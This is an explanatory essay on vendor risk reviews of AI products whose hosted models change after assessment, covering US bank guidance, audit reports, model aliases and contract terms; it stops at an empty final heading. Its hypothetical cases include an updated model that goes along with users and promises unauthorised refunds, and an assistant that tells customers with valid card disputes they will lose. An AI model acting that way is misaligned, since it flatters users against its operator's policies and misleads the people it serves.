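# Vendor Risk Assessment and AI Models That Keep Changing

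## How vendor reviews work and how AI models change

Third-party risk assessment, or vendor review, is the set of checks an organisation makes on a supplier before and during a contract. A bank that outsources its card processing, or a hospital that rents scheduling software, gives up some control over work it is still responsible for. The organisation tries to find out whether the supplier is solvent, careful with data and able to keep running, and to settle in advance what happens if the supplier fails.

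AI products complicate vendor reviews, partly because more firms are involved. The organisation using the product (the customer) often buys it from one firm (the vendor), while another firm (the model developer) trained the model inside it. That model is commonly a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that many products use. It is also usually a hosted model, meaning that it runs on the provider's computers, the product reaches it over the internet, and the provider decides which version runs on any given day.

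### Sorting and questioning suppliers

US banking regulators have published one of the fullest descriptions of a generic vendor review. In June 2023 the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued joint guidance on third parties of every kind, from payment processors to consultants. The guidance lacks the force of law, and in September 2026 the regulators proposed a less detailed replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The 2023 text divides a supplier relationship into five stages: planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, ongoing monitoring and termination. In its covering bulletin, *Third-Party Relationships* (2023), the OCC said the guidance applied to banks of all sizes.

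A customer with hundreds of suppliers cannot examine them all closely, so it first sorts them. Under the OCC guidance, banks look hardest at suppliers that support "critical activities", which are those that could expose the bank to significant risk if the supplier fails, or that significantly affect customers, finances or operations. Each bank decides which activities are critical, so an activity that is critical at one bank may be minor at another.

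The questionnaire comes next. Gaudam Thiyagarajan and Nivathan Somasundharam, writing for the professional association ISACA, mention two standard sets, the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire and the Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire, alongside in-house forms of 200 to 1,000 questions. They object that generic yes-or-no questions measure a vendor's overall security but miss the risk in how a particular customer uses the product. Both run a company that sells vendor-risk software, so they have a commercial reason to criticize the older method.

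The bank regulators list fourteen areas to examine at this stage, including ownership, financial condition, key staff, information security, insurance and reliance on subcontractors. The list does not include the behaviour of an AI model, but the general advice to assess whether the supplier can "perform the activity as expected" is broad enough to cover it. Some commenters on the draft asked for more material on artificial intelligence, but the OCC and the other agencies kept the text general, saying it already covered every kind of supplier relationship.

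### Audit reports and certificates

Vendors answer questionnaires themselves, so customers also ask for outside evidence, usually a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* (Pierce, 2026), an auditor's introduction, describes it as the report that most online software companies must produce during a sale. An independent accounting firm examines the vendor's controls, meaning its procedures and technical safeguards, against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023) has five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is required, and the vendor chooses which of the others to include.

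A Type 1 report covers the vendor's description of its system and the design of its controls. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period. The Cloud Security Alliance compares a Type 1 report to a snapshot and a Type 2 report to a movie. According to Microsoft, the auditor's opinion in a Type 2 report concerns whether the company described its controls fairly, designed them appropriately and operated them effectively throughout the period.

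An auditor can examine how a vendor handles change. According to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022), the AICPA added a point to its guidance about identifying, testing and implementing software patches. But a KPMG white paper notes that the audit starts from the vendor's own "service commitments and system requirements". If the vendor has made no commitments about how its model answers, the auditor has little to test on that subject.

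OpenAI, a large model developer, provides an example of this evidence. According to its *Trust Portal*, its latest SOC 2 report runs from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 and covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. It does not cover processing integrity, the category closest to whether a system's outputs are right. The scope is also set by product. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) has a single line for the programming platform through which other firms use its models, with no model versions. Another line is for OpenAI Presence, a managed service for "continuously improving" voice and chat agents that deal with a company's customers. Buyers of Presence pay partly for frequent change, and the product stays on the list as it changes.

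The period a report covers matters as much as its scope. Microsoft issues reports on its cloud services twice a year, each covering the previous twelve months, and publishes each one about six weeks after its period ends. Each quarter it also issues a "bridge letter" covering the previous three months. The bridge letter is Microsoft's own statement, so customers again have to rely on the vendor's word for the most recent months.

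The other common document is a certificate of conformity with ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for information security management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to find and treat risks to its data. The IEC (2022), which publishes the standard jointly with ISO, says the requirements are intended for organisations of any type or size. According to the explanation reproduced in StandICT.eu's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, conformity means that the organisation has a system for managing risks to the data it owns or handles. The certificate lasts three years. *What is a certification cycle?*, by the certification firm Brand Compliance, describes an initial audit, a lighter surveillance audit in each of the next two years, and then recertification. Some certifiers had been issuing one-year certificates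 to make sure clients paid for the next audit, but European Accreditation's *Question 51.7 Certification Documents and Consistency with Recertification Cycle* (2026) rules this out. A developer could release several generations of a model during the three years, and the certificate would stay valid as long as the developer's security management continued to meet the standard.

### Contract, monitoring and exit

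Next the customer turns what it has learned into contract terms. The OCC guidance suggests performance measures, a right to audit, deadlines for reporting security breaches and control over subcontractors. It also suggests that the supplier give notice of "significant strategic or operational changes", such as mergers, new subcontractors and changes of key personnel. The examples don't include a new model version. A lawyer could argue that it belongs under the closing phrase, "other business initiatives that could affect the activities involved", but a customer would be unwise to rely on that argument. The regulators also acknowledge that a bank may have little bargaining power. They advise a bank in that position to work out what risk remains and, if that risk is unacceptable, to find another supplier or do the work itself.

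The bank continues to monitor the supplier after the contract is signed. Under the guidance, this typically means reading the supplier's reports, meeting its staff and testing the bank's own controls. In some cases the bank also tests the supplier's controls directly. Several commenters wanted the regulators to recommend continuous, real-time monitoring over periodic assessment, but the regulators declined to favour either.

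Traditional vendor reviews still rely on annual questionnaires and point-in-time audits. In the ISACA article, Thiyagarajan and Somasundharam argue that this approach suits online software badly because suppliers constantly add features and a customer's exposure can shift within weeks. Customers also approve a product for one purpose and later connect it to more sensitive data without a new review. This mismatch between review schedules and products predates the current AI boom. A hosted model can also change in ways that show only in its answers, while its features, price and interface stay the same.

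In the last step, exit, the customer plans how to move the work elsewhere, how long that will take, and how to get its data back or have the supplier destroy it. With an AI product, the customer may also need this plan if it dislikes a new version, because leaving may be the only way to refuse it.

### Three meanings of "adaptive"

People call an AI model adaptive when its behaviour in use can change after assessment. They also use the word more loosely, so it helps to distinguish three situations.

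The most literal case of a changing model is one that learns in use. For example, a spam filter may adjust itself each time a user marks a message as junk. Friday's model then differs from Monday's even though nobody has released a new version, and two customers who started with identical copies may end up with different filters.

In products that run on large language models, it is far more common for the provider to replace the model or alter something around it than for the model to keep learning during use. The model learns nothing between these changes, but they result in behaviour drift, a change in how a deployed system responds to the same inputs. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the term "silent update" for a change that materially affects what users see without a public disclosure tying it to a named version and date.

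In the third situation, called data drift, the model stays the same but becomes less accurate because its inputs or surroundings change. For example, a model that predicts loan defaults and was trained on data from years of low interest rates will do worse when rates rise. Requiring the vendor to announce updates doesn't help here, because the model hasn't been updated.

A customer can distinguish behaviour drift from data drift by repeating questions from the original assessment. If the answers differ by more than the ordinary variation in a language model's replies, the model's behaviour has drifted. Under data drift, the model gives the same answers as before, but those answers are now wrong or real users have started asking different questions.

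### Where a hosted system can change

"The model changed" is itself an imprecise phrase, since a hosted system has several layers. Abraham and Bucknall distinguish three.

The model layer contains the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns input into output. A developer can change them by training the model further. It can also replace the model with a smaller one that imitates it (distillation), or store the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model costs less to run (quantisation).

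The system layer is everything that surrounds the model's weights in operation. It includes the system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's words, and filters that block certain requests or replies. It also includes retrieval, which looks up documents for the model to draw on, and routing, which decides which of several models handles a request. A provider can make an assistant noticeably more cautious by tightening a filter without changing the weights.

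The surface layer is the route by which people reach the model. A developer's public chatbot and its programming interface (API), which other companies' software calls, may run different versions of the model under different instructions. In Abraham and Bucknall's sample, seven companies offer both, and none discloses which dated version its chatbot runs. An employee who tries the chatbot has therefore not tested what a vendor's product will get through the API. The host also matters. Microsoft's Azure service, by default, runs OpenAI models with a content filter that OpenAI's own API does not apply.

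Model names add to the confusion because some refer to one fixed version, called a snapshot, while others are aliases that the provider can point at newer versions. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered the alias "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases under that name over nineteen months. Finding out how often such changes alter behaviour, and whether customers notice, requires measurement.

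Different parties control different parts of an AI product. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) lists the "ingredients" of an imaginary meeting summariser: the foundation model, any specialised training, the sources it retrieves, the system prompt and the surrounding software. In a typical purchase, the developer supplies the foundation model, the vendor supplies most of the rest, and the customer supplies some of the documents. The paper compares this with food manufacturing, where a batch number lets a producer trace a contaminated ingredient back to its supplier. Similar records for AI systems are still in development.

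### An assistant that passed review in January

Suppose an online furniture shop buys a customer-service assistant from a small software vendor. The vendor's product calls a developer's hosted model by its alias. In January the shop reviews the vendor, reads its documents and runs 200 sample conversations. The assistant never offers a refund after the shop's 30-day limit, and the product passes. In March the developer points the alias at a newer model that is more likely to go along with users. Although the vendor has not changed its own code, the assistant begins to promise late refunds to customers who complain at length.

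| Document from the January review | Its standing after the March change |
|---|---|
| Vendor's accounts and insurance papers | Still true |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report for the year to September | Still true of that year, which ended before the change |
| ISO 27001 certificate | Still true |
| Questionnaire answers on encryption, staff access and data location | Still true |
| Questionnaire answer naming the model by its alias | True to the letter, but the name now refers to a different model |
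| Contractual promise of 99.9% uptime | Still kept |
| Record of the 200 sample conversations | No longer describes the assistant in service |
| Risk rating that assumed the assistant keeps to the refund policy | Wrong |

Most of the documents in the vendor file remain valid when the model changes. Only the few about what the assistant does become outdated, and the shop had to produce those itself.

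Other parts of the review might still catch the problem later. The vendor's next SOC 2 report will cover March, and the auditor may check whether the vendor followed its procedure for testing changes. But the vendor made no change, so there may be no record to check. Customer complaints are more likely to reveal the problem, and the OCC guidance lists trends in complaints among the things to monitor. However, customers seldom complain about an unexpected refund, so the shop may first hear of the problem from its accountants.

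The January file would have stayed useful for longer if it had included a contract for a fixed snapshot and an agreement to repeat the 200 conversations before any switch. People disagree about whether such terms are available and whether they would be enough. The question is whether ordinary vendor risk frameworks can cover an AI model that may change after the review, turn out to have abilities nobody listed at purchase, or be used by someone who wants to do harm.

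One view is that existing frameworks are enough, because they already call for monitoring in proportion to risk and a model update is just another change at a supplier. Another is that the frameworks are sound but incomplete, and need only AI-specific questions and contract terms, such as notice of new versions and a right to test them. A third is that a supplier review cannot cover a model that did not exist at the time, so each significant change needs its own check against thresholds set in advance.

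## The view that existing frameworks are enough

US bank regulators have made the fullest official case for relying on existing frameworks. Banks used outsourced software and statistical models for decades before large language models arrived, so their regulators already had guidance on both. In 2023 the regulators declined to add material on AI to their third-party guidance. Their September 2026 proposal and November 2026 framework both favour general principles over rules written for AI. However, their April 2026 guidance on banks' models leaves out the newest kinds of AI, which is a problem for the view that general principles are enough.

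### The OCC's framework for examiners

The November framework is the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), also known as Bulletin 2026-54. The OCC wrote it to help its examiners, who inspect national banks, evaluate how banks use AI in everyday business such as lending, payments, fraud detection and customer service.

The title is misleading because "superintelligence" usually means a machine far more capable than any human. The OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything that a federal statute defines as artificial intelligence, including a simple fraud filter, and for the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". It cites a recent executive order for the term. The OCC also says that AI helped prepare the document and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

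The main instruction to examiners is not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. The OCC says AI can create or worsen risks that banks already manage, such as credit, compliance and operational risk. For example, if a lending model wrongly rejects applicants, the bank has a compliance problem, which it already has staff to handle. A bank also does not have to define a separate "risk appetite" for AI, meaning a statement of how much risk it is willing to take.

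The OCC also suggests that controls should become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow. A bank may rate each use of AI by those consequences, how much authority it has given the system and how closely people supervise it. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

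This is practical advice for a customer assessing a vendor. A bank that can't judge a neural network can still find out whether a product moves money, and the answer usually stays the same when the developer releases a new model. But a rating based on consequences only measures how bad a failure would be. A new model in the same role can fail more often without changing the rating, so the bank still has to test or monitor the product.

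According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC's framework is not intended to set enforceable standards, and banks are not expected to assess themselves against it. Banks' lawyers are still reading it closely because it indicates what examiners may ask. In PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026), Alexander Boyd, an attorney at Polsinelli, advises banks to document what their AI tools may do, which customer data the tools can reach and who can shut them down. He also urges banks to review those controls alongside their vendor contracts.

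### Vendors and model updates in the framework

The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components under six "pillars". Component 2.9, "Third-Party & Vendor Risk", belongs to the assurance pillar, together with testing, documentation and internal audit. The OCC describes assurance as evidence that controls "continue to operate effectively". This placement is sensible for vendors whose models change, because it treats vendor risk as something that needs continuing evidence as well as a check before purchase. However, the framework is addressed to examiners and sets no requirements, so component 2.9 gives a bank no new right to demand that evidence from a vendor.

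Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes several other components that deal with change more directly. Before deployment, and again after a "material change", a bank may document what a system is for, which data it can use, what actions it can take and when a person must step in. It may also repeat its risk rating after such a change, and reconsider privacy when the model or provider changes.

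The OCC applies the same approach to validation and monitoring. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the scope and frequency of a bank's checks may depend on how fast a system changes, how much its answers vary and how much the bank relies on "third-party or continuously updated models". Monitoring may cover average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. For more consequential or autonomous systems, a bank may also plan and test how it would detect a failure, suspend the system and keep operating without it.

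Suppose a bank buys an assistant that answers customers' questions about disputed card payments. The vendor's product calls a hosted model by its alias. Before launch, the bank records that the assistant may explain the disputes process but may not discourage a claim. The model's developer then points the alias at a newer model, and the assistant starts telling customers with valid claims that they will probably lose.

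A bank that reads a sample of conversations each week has a good chance of catching this, but one that waits to be told about a material change may hear nothing, as in the furniture shop's case. Both banks could defend their approach under the framework, because nearly everything in it is something a bank "may" do. The OCC has anticipated that models will be updated, but it lets each bank decide how closely to check for updates.

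### The proposal to replace the 2023 guidance

On 11 September 2026, eight weeks before the OCC issued its framework, the three bank regulators and the National Credit Union Administration proposed to replace the 2023 third-party guidance. They said they wanted to move away from "overly broad, process-driven approaches". Morrison Foerster lists the proposal's four components: identifying and assessing risks, overseeing them in proportion to their significance, deciding which remaining risks to accept, and setting up governance.

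| Subject | 2023 guidance | September 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Five stages of a supplier relationship | Four components of risk management |
| Suppliers that need the closest oversight | Those that support "critical activities" | "Higher-risk" relationships, which the bank identifies by the size and likelihood of harm |
| Contracts and monitoring | Lists of factors to consider | No such lists |
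| Inventory of suppliers | Complete | Optional for low-risk suppliers |
| Banks' own risk assessments | No comparable deference from examiners | Examiners give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" |

The end of the "critical activities" category may matter less than it seems, because Morrison Foerster expect many of the same suppliers to count as higher-risk. But the new definition fits some AI failures poorly. It covers relationships whose disruption could lead to a non-trivial violation of law or materially harm the bank's finances. "Disruption" naturally describes an outage at a payment processor, but the card-disputes assistant answers every customer promptly and gives some of them bad advice. A cautious bank would probably include the assistant anyway, since misleading customers about disputed payments may break the law. However, the 2023 definition also covered activities with a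 significant effect on customers, so a bank could have included the assistant on that basis without first deciding whether anything illegal might happen.

Other parts of the proposal could help banks that buy AI. The regulators would recognise that banks can share the work of managing suppliers, such as through a consortium. Twenty banks that use the same hosted model could then split the cost of one good set of tests and of repeating it after each update, which few small banks could afford alone. The regulators would also let a bank accept a young financial technology company that won't allow site visits or can't share some information, if other factors make up for this. This would make it easier for banks to buy from AI start-ups, but would also let them do so with less information about the supplier.

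The proposal is not final. Comments were due by 16 November, but on 13 November the regulators extended the comment period (Federal Reserve Board, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). They plan to rescind the 2023 guidance once they finalise its replacement, which would also be non-binding.

### The case for general principles

The main argument for the regulators' approach is that broad principles still apply when technology changes. A rule about chatbots would have needed rewriting once AI agents began to act on accounts, but a rule about consequences covers both. The OCC keeps the details in a framework that it calls a "living document" and expects to update regularly, so it can revise its advice on AI without changing the principles.

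The history of bank guidance partly supports this argument. The regulators' 2011 guidance on models lasted fifteen years, through large changes in how banks built them. But narrow guidance can last too. An OCC bulletin on credit scoring, a single kind of model, was in place from 1997 until April 2026. The general third-party guidance of 2023 may last only a little over three years. The regulators are replacing it because they think it is too detailed and discourages innovative suppliers, so a change of policy can end general guidance as easily as narrow guidance.

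Supporters of this view also point out that the customer stays accountable. Morrison Foerster explains that under the September proposal, banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities. A bank that is liable for its assistant's bad advice has a reason to monitor the assistant, whatever technology is behind it. The bank is also better placed than a regulator to know what the assistant is for and how much harm a mistake could do.

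Being accountable gives a bank a reason to investigate its vendors, but the bank can't always get the information it needs. The regulators acknowledged a version of this problem on the day they published the proposal. According to Campbell (2026), in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, they said that core service providers, the firms that run banks' basic account systems, sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence. They proposed more supervisory oversight of these providers, evidently because liability alone had not been enough. If a bank can struggle to learn enough about its core provider, it will probably struggle with a model developer it has no direct contract with.

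Accountability also depends on enforcement. Under the proposal, supervisors could not act against a bank solely for departing from the guidance. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, warning that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks. A bank that breaks the law can still be penalised or sued, but the AI problems in question often start without an obvious violation. Examiners are useful partly because they can object to weak monitoring before it has hurt anyone.

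Third, the regulators say their approach would let banks and examiners concentrate on material risks instead of "check-the-box exercises". Their worry about checklists is reasonable. The furniture shop had a formally correct answer on file about which model it was using, but this didn't help when the model changed. A customer may spend its time better by asking what could go wrong with the product and how it would notice.

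Lists are still useful, especially to customers with little expertise or bargaining power. A small bank may not think to ask about aliases until it sees the question on a form. It can also tell a reluctant vendor that its regulator recommends asking, which is harder if the regulator has withdrawn the recommendation. The regulators can correctly reply that their 2023 lists never mentioned model updates. This shows that a long list can still miss the important question, but it is equally a reason to write a better list.

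The regulators' view also has support outside government. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, written two weeks after the September proposal, Harker (2026) starts from federal regulators' decision not to issue AI rules and argues that examiners can use their existing tools to make sure AI systems operate safely.

### What the April guidance leaves out

Model risk management is the practice, developed in banking, of validating and monitoring the models an organisation relies on. It is the part of bank supervision most useful for checking a model rather than the company that sells it. On 17 April 2026, bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the subject with the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued as Bulletin 2026-13, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2.

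The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A typical example is a model that predicts loan defaults. Validation includes checking whether the model's design makes sense and comparing its estimates with what happened. If the model predicted that 2% of borrowers would default and 4% did, the bank knows that the model underestimated defaults.

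The regulators then exclude generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions. The OCC's reason is that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The card-disputes assistant is therefore out of scope, along with most other products that run on large language models.

The exclusion also removes such products from the guidance's section on vendors. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the section addresses banks that cannot validate a supplier's model or get the information they ask for from its developer. The principles still apply to those banks. If a vendor customises a model for a bank, the bank should document, justify and evaluate the adjustments. This advice covers conventional credit-scoring models, but it would also have been useful to banks that buy an assistant running on a hosted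 language model, where information is often scarcer.

Orrick also reports that the regulators withdrew a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering without replacing it. That statement had specifically clarified the flexibility for rapid updates. The models still fall under the general guidance if they meet its definition. This is a small example of what can be lost when regulators replace detailed texts with general ones.

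The exclusion looks like a concession that the existing frameworks are not enough. Broad principles are supposed to cope with new and fast-changing technology, but the regulators said they were not applying them because the technology was new and changing fast. They also defined the exclusion by type of technology, seven months before the OCC told examiners that consequences matter more than sophistication. The April guidance can therefore cover a conventional model with a smaller role while excluding a generative model that makes high-stakes decisions.

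Regulators had already expressed doubts about how to validate advanced AI. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes an OCC report that lists "validation challenges where industry approaches are evolving" among the difficulties. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called for assessing whether existing supervisory guidance on AI is "fit for the future". In the April bulletin, the regulators said they planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds.

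The best reply is that the April document is only one part of bank supervision. A bank that uses generative AI still has to operate safely and soundly, obey the law and manage its suppliers. According to Newsroom America, the OCC repeated when it issued the November framework that it expects this of all activities, traditional or novel. Stanley (2026) makes the same point about the April exclusion in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, arguing that banks must still confront the risks even though regulators have signalled that AI is moving too fast for definitive guidance.

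The November framework also covers some of what the April principles leave out. The OCC explains in a footnote that the April principles apply to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, so the framework is "more applicable" to generative and agentic models. Morrison Foerster adds that certain principles of model risk management may be "instructive" for AI more widely. For example, a bank could compare outcomes with expectations by having staff grade a sample of the assistant's answers each month.

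This reply shows that banks still have a duty to manage generative AI, but it is weaker on how they should do so. A bank told to operate soundly still has to work out how to test a hosted model that may change next week, and the April guidance was the obvious place to explain that. Banks can take ideas from the framework, but the OCC addressed it to examiners and told banks they need not use it.

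The framework is also awkward evidence for the view it supports, because if existing practice were enough without additions, the OCC would have had little need for sixteen components written mainly with generative and agentic AI in mind. A defender could answer that most of the components are old subjects, such as privacy, cybersecurity and internal audit, with new examples. That is fair, but it puts the OCC close to the second view, that the frameworks are sound but need AI-specific additions. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether those additions should be optional reading for examiners or questions that vendors have to answer.

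### Criticism from the banking industry

A common complaint about the April guidance is that it leaves banks to answer questions the regulators should have answered. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers must now sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, for themselves. It cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025 and that standard insurance policies leave significant gaps in cover.

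The growth figure sounds worse than it is, because hardly any businesses used generative AI in 2021, so there was little to sue over. The gaps in insurance are more relevant. The regulators' approach relies on banks bearing the cost of their suppliers' mistakes, and a bank may assume that its insurer will share that cost when the policy excludes it.

The consultancy Protiviti (2026) makes a different criticism, that both the 2011 guidance and its replacement fall short because the risks of generative and agentic AI extend beyond traditional model risk. Consultancies earn money from this kind of gap, but the argument is plausible, because an agent with access to customer accounts can do damage through its permissions even if its underlying model is accurate. If Protiviti is right, the April exclusion is a smaller loss to banks than it first appears, since the old methods would have covered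 only part of the problem. Bringing generative AI back into scope would then not be enough.

Smaller banks have a particular reason to want more help. The regulators expect the April guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and a community bank that buys its AI from vendors is unlikely to employ anyone who could design tests from general principles. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have taken a more concrete approach. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

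## The view that AI-specific questions and contract terms close the gap

The state agencies' questions reflect a second view, that banks should keep the vendor review and add what ordinary forms leave out about AI. Its supporters agree with federal regulators that banks know how to manage suppliers, but doubt that every bank will think of the right questions on its own. McKenzie (2026), in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors*, argues that banks need to ask their vendors hard questions because they are becoming accountable for decision-making systems they did not design and have no real insight into.

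Many bankers seem to want help with those questions. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which lobbies for retail banks, told the White House's science office that existing regulation was "well-positioned to accommodate AI", but said banks and examiners still needed a clear, shared understanding of what regulators expect, including for AI bought from third parties. Community bank executives go further in Ni (2026), *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI*. They rely on vendors to keep up with AI and want regulators to set standards for the extra risk.

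### Public lists of AI questions

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the umbrella group for the state agencies, released its resource for examiners on 16 September 2026, according to a notice carried by Targeted News Service. Five days earlier, federal regulators had proposed to drop the lists from their third-party guidance. The state resource covers state-licensed nonbank companies as well as banks. It also covers generative AI (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026), so the card-disputes assistant is within its scope.

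One question examiners ask is where a bank uses AI. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026) warns that a bank that answers "nowhere" may still have to produce its vendor inventory, its list of approved tools and its records of recent platform changes, because a vendor may have added AI in a routine update. Asking for these records is a good way to test the bank's answer, but they will mostly consist of what vendors announced, so they may miss a new model behind an alias.

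Federal examiners also ask about AI, although their agencies' third-party guidance is general. In June 2026, before the OCC published its framework for examiners, The Daily Record (2026) cited three unnamed sources who said OCC and Federal Reserve examiners had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions screening. The examiners were reportedly also asking about vendors, subcontractors, "kill switches" and plans for failures. The practical difference between the first two views is therefore smaller than it seems, and a bank can now prepare for these questions with either the state list or the OCC's framework, which also covers vendor risk and generative AI.

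The US Treasury has released a much longer list, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework of 19 February 2026. More than 100 financial institutions helped develop it, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026). It starts from the four functions in the National Institute of Standards and Technology's general AI framework (govern, map, measure and manage). It then adds 230 controls for banks, insurers, investment firms and their third-party providers (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026), so a vendor can work through the same list as its customers. JD Supra's *U.S. Treasury Releases AI Risk Management Tools for Financial Institutions* mentions vendor risk and the origin of data among the subjects, and describes a guidebook and worked examples.

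A bank first fills in a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* explains that the controls are grouped by stage of adoption, which lets a bank match its effort to its use of AI. Small banks therefore don't have to start with all 230 controls. However, a bank with a single AI product is at an early stage even if that product decides who gets a loan, so it should also apply the OCC's test of how much harm a failure could do.

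The Treasury released a glossary with the framework. American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* attributes confusion among banks to inconsistent terms and generic guidelines. Independent Banker, a magazine for community banks, reports that the glossary can help translate technical concepts during vendor due diligence. Shared definitions are useful because a vendor that uses "new version" only for its own software can truthfully report no new versions in a year when the underlying model changed three times.

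Standard questionnaires have also expanded to cover AI. The Cloud Security Alliance, which publishes the Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire, released an AI version in 2025. The accompanying list of controls divides responsibility among cloud hosts, model providers, application providers and customers, which helps a customer send each question to a firm that may be able to answer it.

### The main additions

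Most of these lists cover far more than changes to a model. For a customer worried about such changes, seven additions matter most.

**Notice of model changes** addresses behaviour drift that the customer would not otherwise know to look for. Good evidence would be a dated change log and copies of past notices. A vendor can produce both for its own system prompt, filters and retrieval sources, but for the model itself it can pass on only what the developer announces.

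**Version commitments.** Notice alone does not let a customer refuse a change, so the contract can also name a model snapshot and bar the vendor from switching before the customer has tested the replacement. As evidence of compliance, the vendor can show its configuration and logs of the model name returned with each reply. The vendor can make this promise only if the developer sells snapshots, and can keep it only until the developer retires the one in use. The promise costs the vendor money because customers may want to stay on different versions.

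**Test results** address the risk that the product gives wrong answers in the customer's own work. To judge a claim of "95% accuracy", the customer needs the test date, the model version, the questions, the pass mark and the failures. The vendor can run such tests, but may need the customer to supply questions about the customer's policies. The number of tests also matters. If an assistant handles 200 randomly chosen conversations without a mistake, the customer can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1.5%. At 10,000 conversations a month, that still allows for up to 150 failures.

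**Training-data terms.** One risk is that the vendor or developer will train a model on the customer's confidential data, which is hard to remove afterwards. The vendor should have the relevant evidence, which is its contract with the developer and its data-retention settings. A December 2025 report by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokerages, is quoted in FCI's *Regulatory Reference* and gives an example of a suitable clause that would keep sensitive information out of a vendor's "open-source" generative AI tool. A customer should want broader wording, since a proprietary tool can take in the same data. Another risk is that the developer trained the original model on biased or unlawfully obtained material. A vendor that only rents the model will rarely have evidence about that.

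**Subcontracted model providers.** A vendor may move its product from one developer's model to another's, or send requests to a second model when the first is busy. The customer should ask for a list of every model provider and host, including backups, and for notice before the list changes. The vendor can name these firms because it chose them, but it may know much less about the firms they rely on.

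**Incident reporting.** Many contracts require a vendor to report security breaches, but an assistant discouraging valid card disputes doesn't count as one. An AI clause can define such failures as incidents and set a deadline for reporting them, so that other banks learn of a problem found at one. Past incident reports would be good evidence, but a vendor can produce them only if it looks for failures. Strict privacy terms may stop it from reading the conversations where failures occur, in which case the bank has to look for them itself.

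Audit rights protect the customer if the vendor's other answers are false or outdated. For an AI product, a right to run tests on the live service is usually more useful than a right to visit offices or inspect model weights, which few customers could interpret. A vendor can give customers access to its own logs and test accounts, but it cannot give them a right to audit the model's developer unless its contract with the developer includes one.

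### "How do you notify customers of model changes?"

If the bank puts this question to the vendor of its card-disputes assistant, the vendor could reply that it "communicates material updates in a timely manner through release notes". The bank could file this answer, but would struggle to show later that the vendor had failed to do what it said. A better answer would give the bank facts it could check.

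| What the bank needs to know | Weak answer | Checkable answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model in use | "A leading language model" | The developer's name and a dated snapshot |
| What counts as a change | "Material updates" | A new snapshot, or any edit to the system prompt, filters, retrieval sources or routing |
| Warning period | "Timely" | 30 days, by email to a named person; for urgent security fixes, notice within 24 hours afterwards |
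| Contents of the notice | A link to release notes | Results of the bank's 200 test conversations on the old and new versions |
| The bank's options | None given | Stay on the old snapshot until the developer retires it, or leave without a penalty |
| Past record | None given | Copies of every notice from the past year |

The bank can first check the vendor's past notices. If the developer retired the vendor's snapshot in June, there should be a notice from May. If there isn't one, either the vendor failed to give notice or it was using a different version from the one it named. The bank can then ask for a week of logs and compare the model names in them with the vendor's answer. This checks the vendor's honesty, but it relies on the accuracy of the developer's labels, which customers have limited means of verifying. The bank should also copy the answer into the contract, because a questionnaire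 answer may not bind the vendor.

A vendor might also admit that its product follows the developer's alias and that it learns of changes when the public does. This arrangement is worse, but the answer is useful because the bank now knows it can't rely on notice. It can repeat its test conversations every week or choose another product. A reviewer who scores only for reassuring answers would probably prefer the vague answer.

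### Certificates in place of answers

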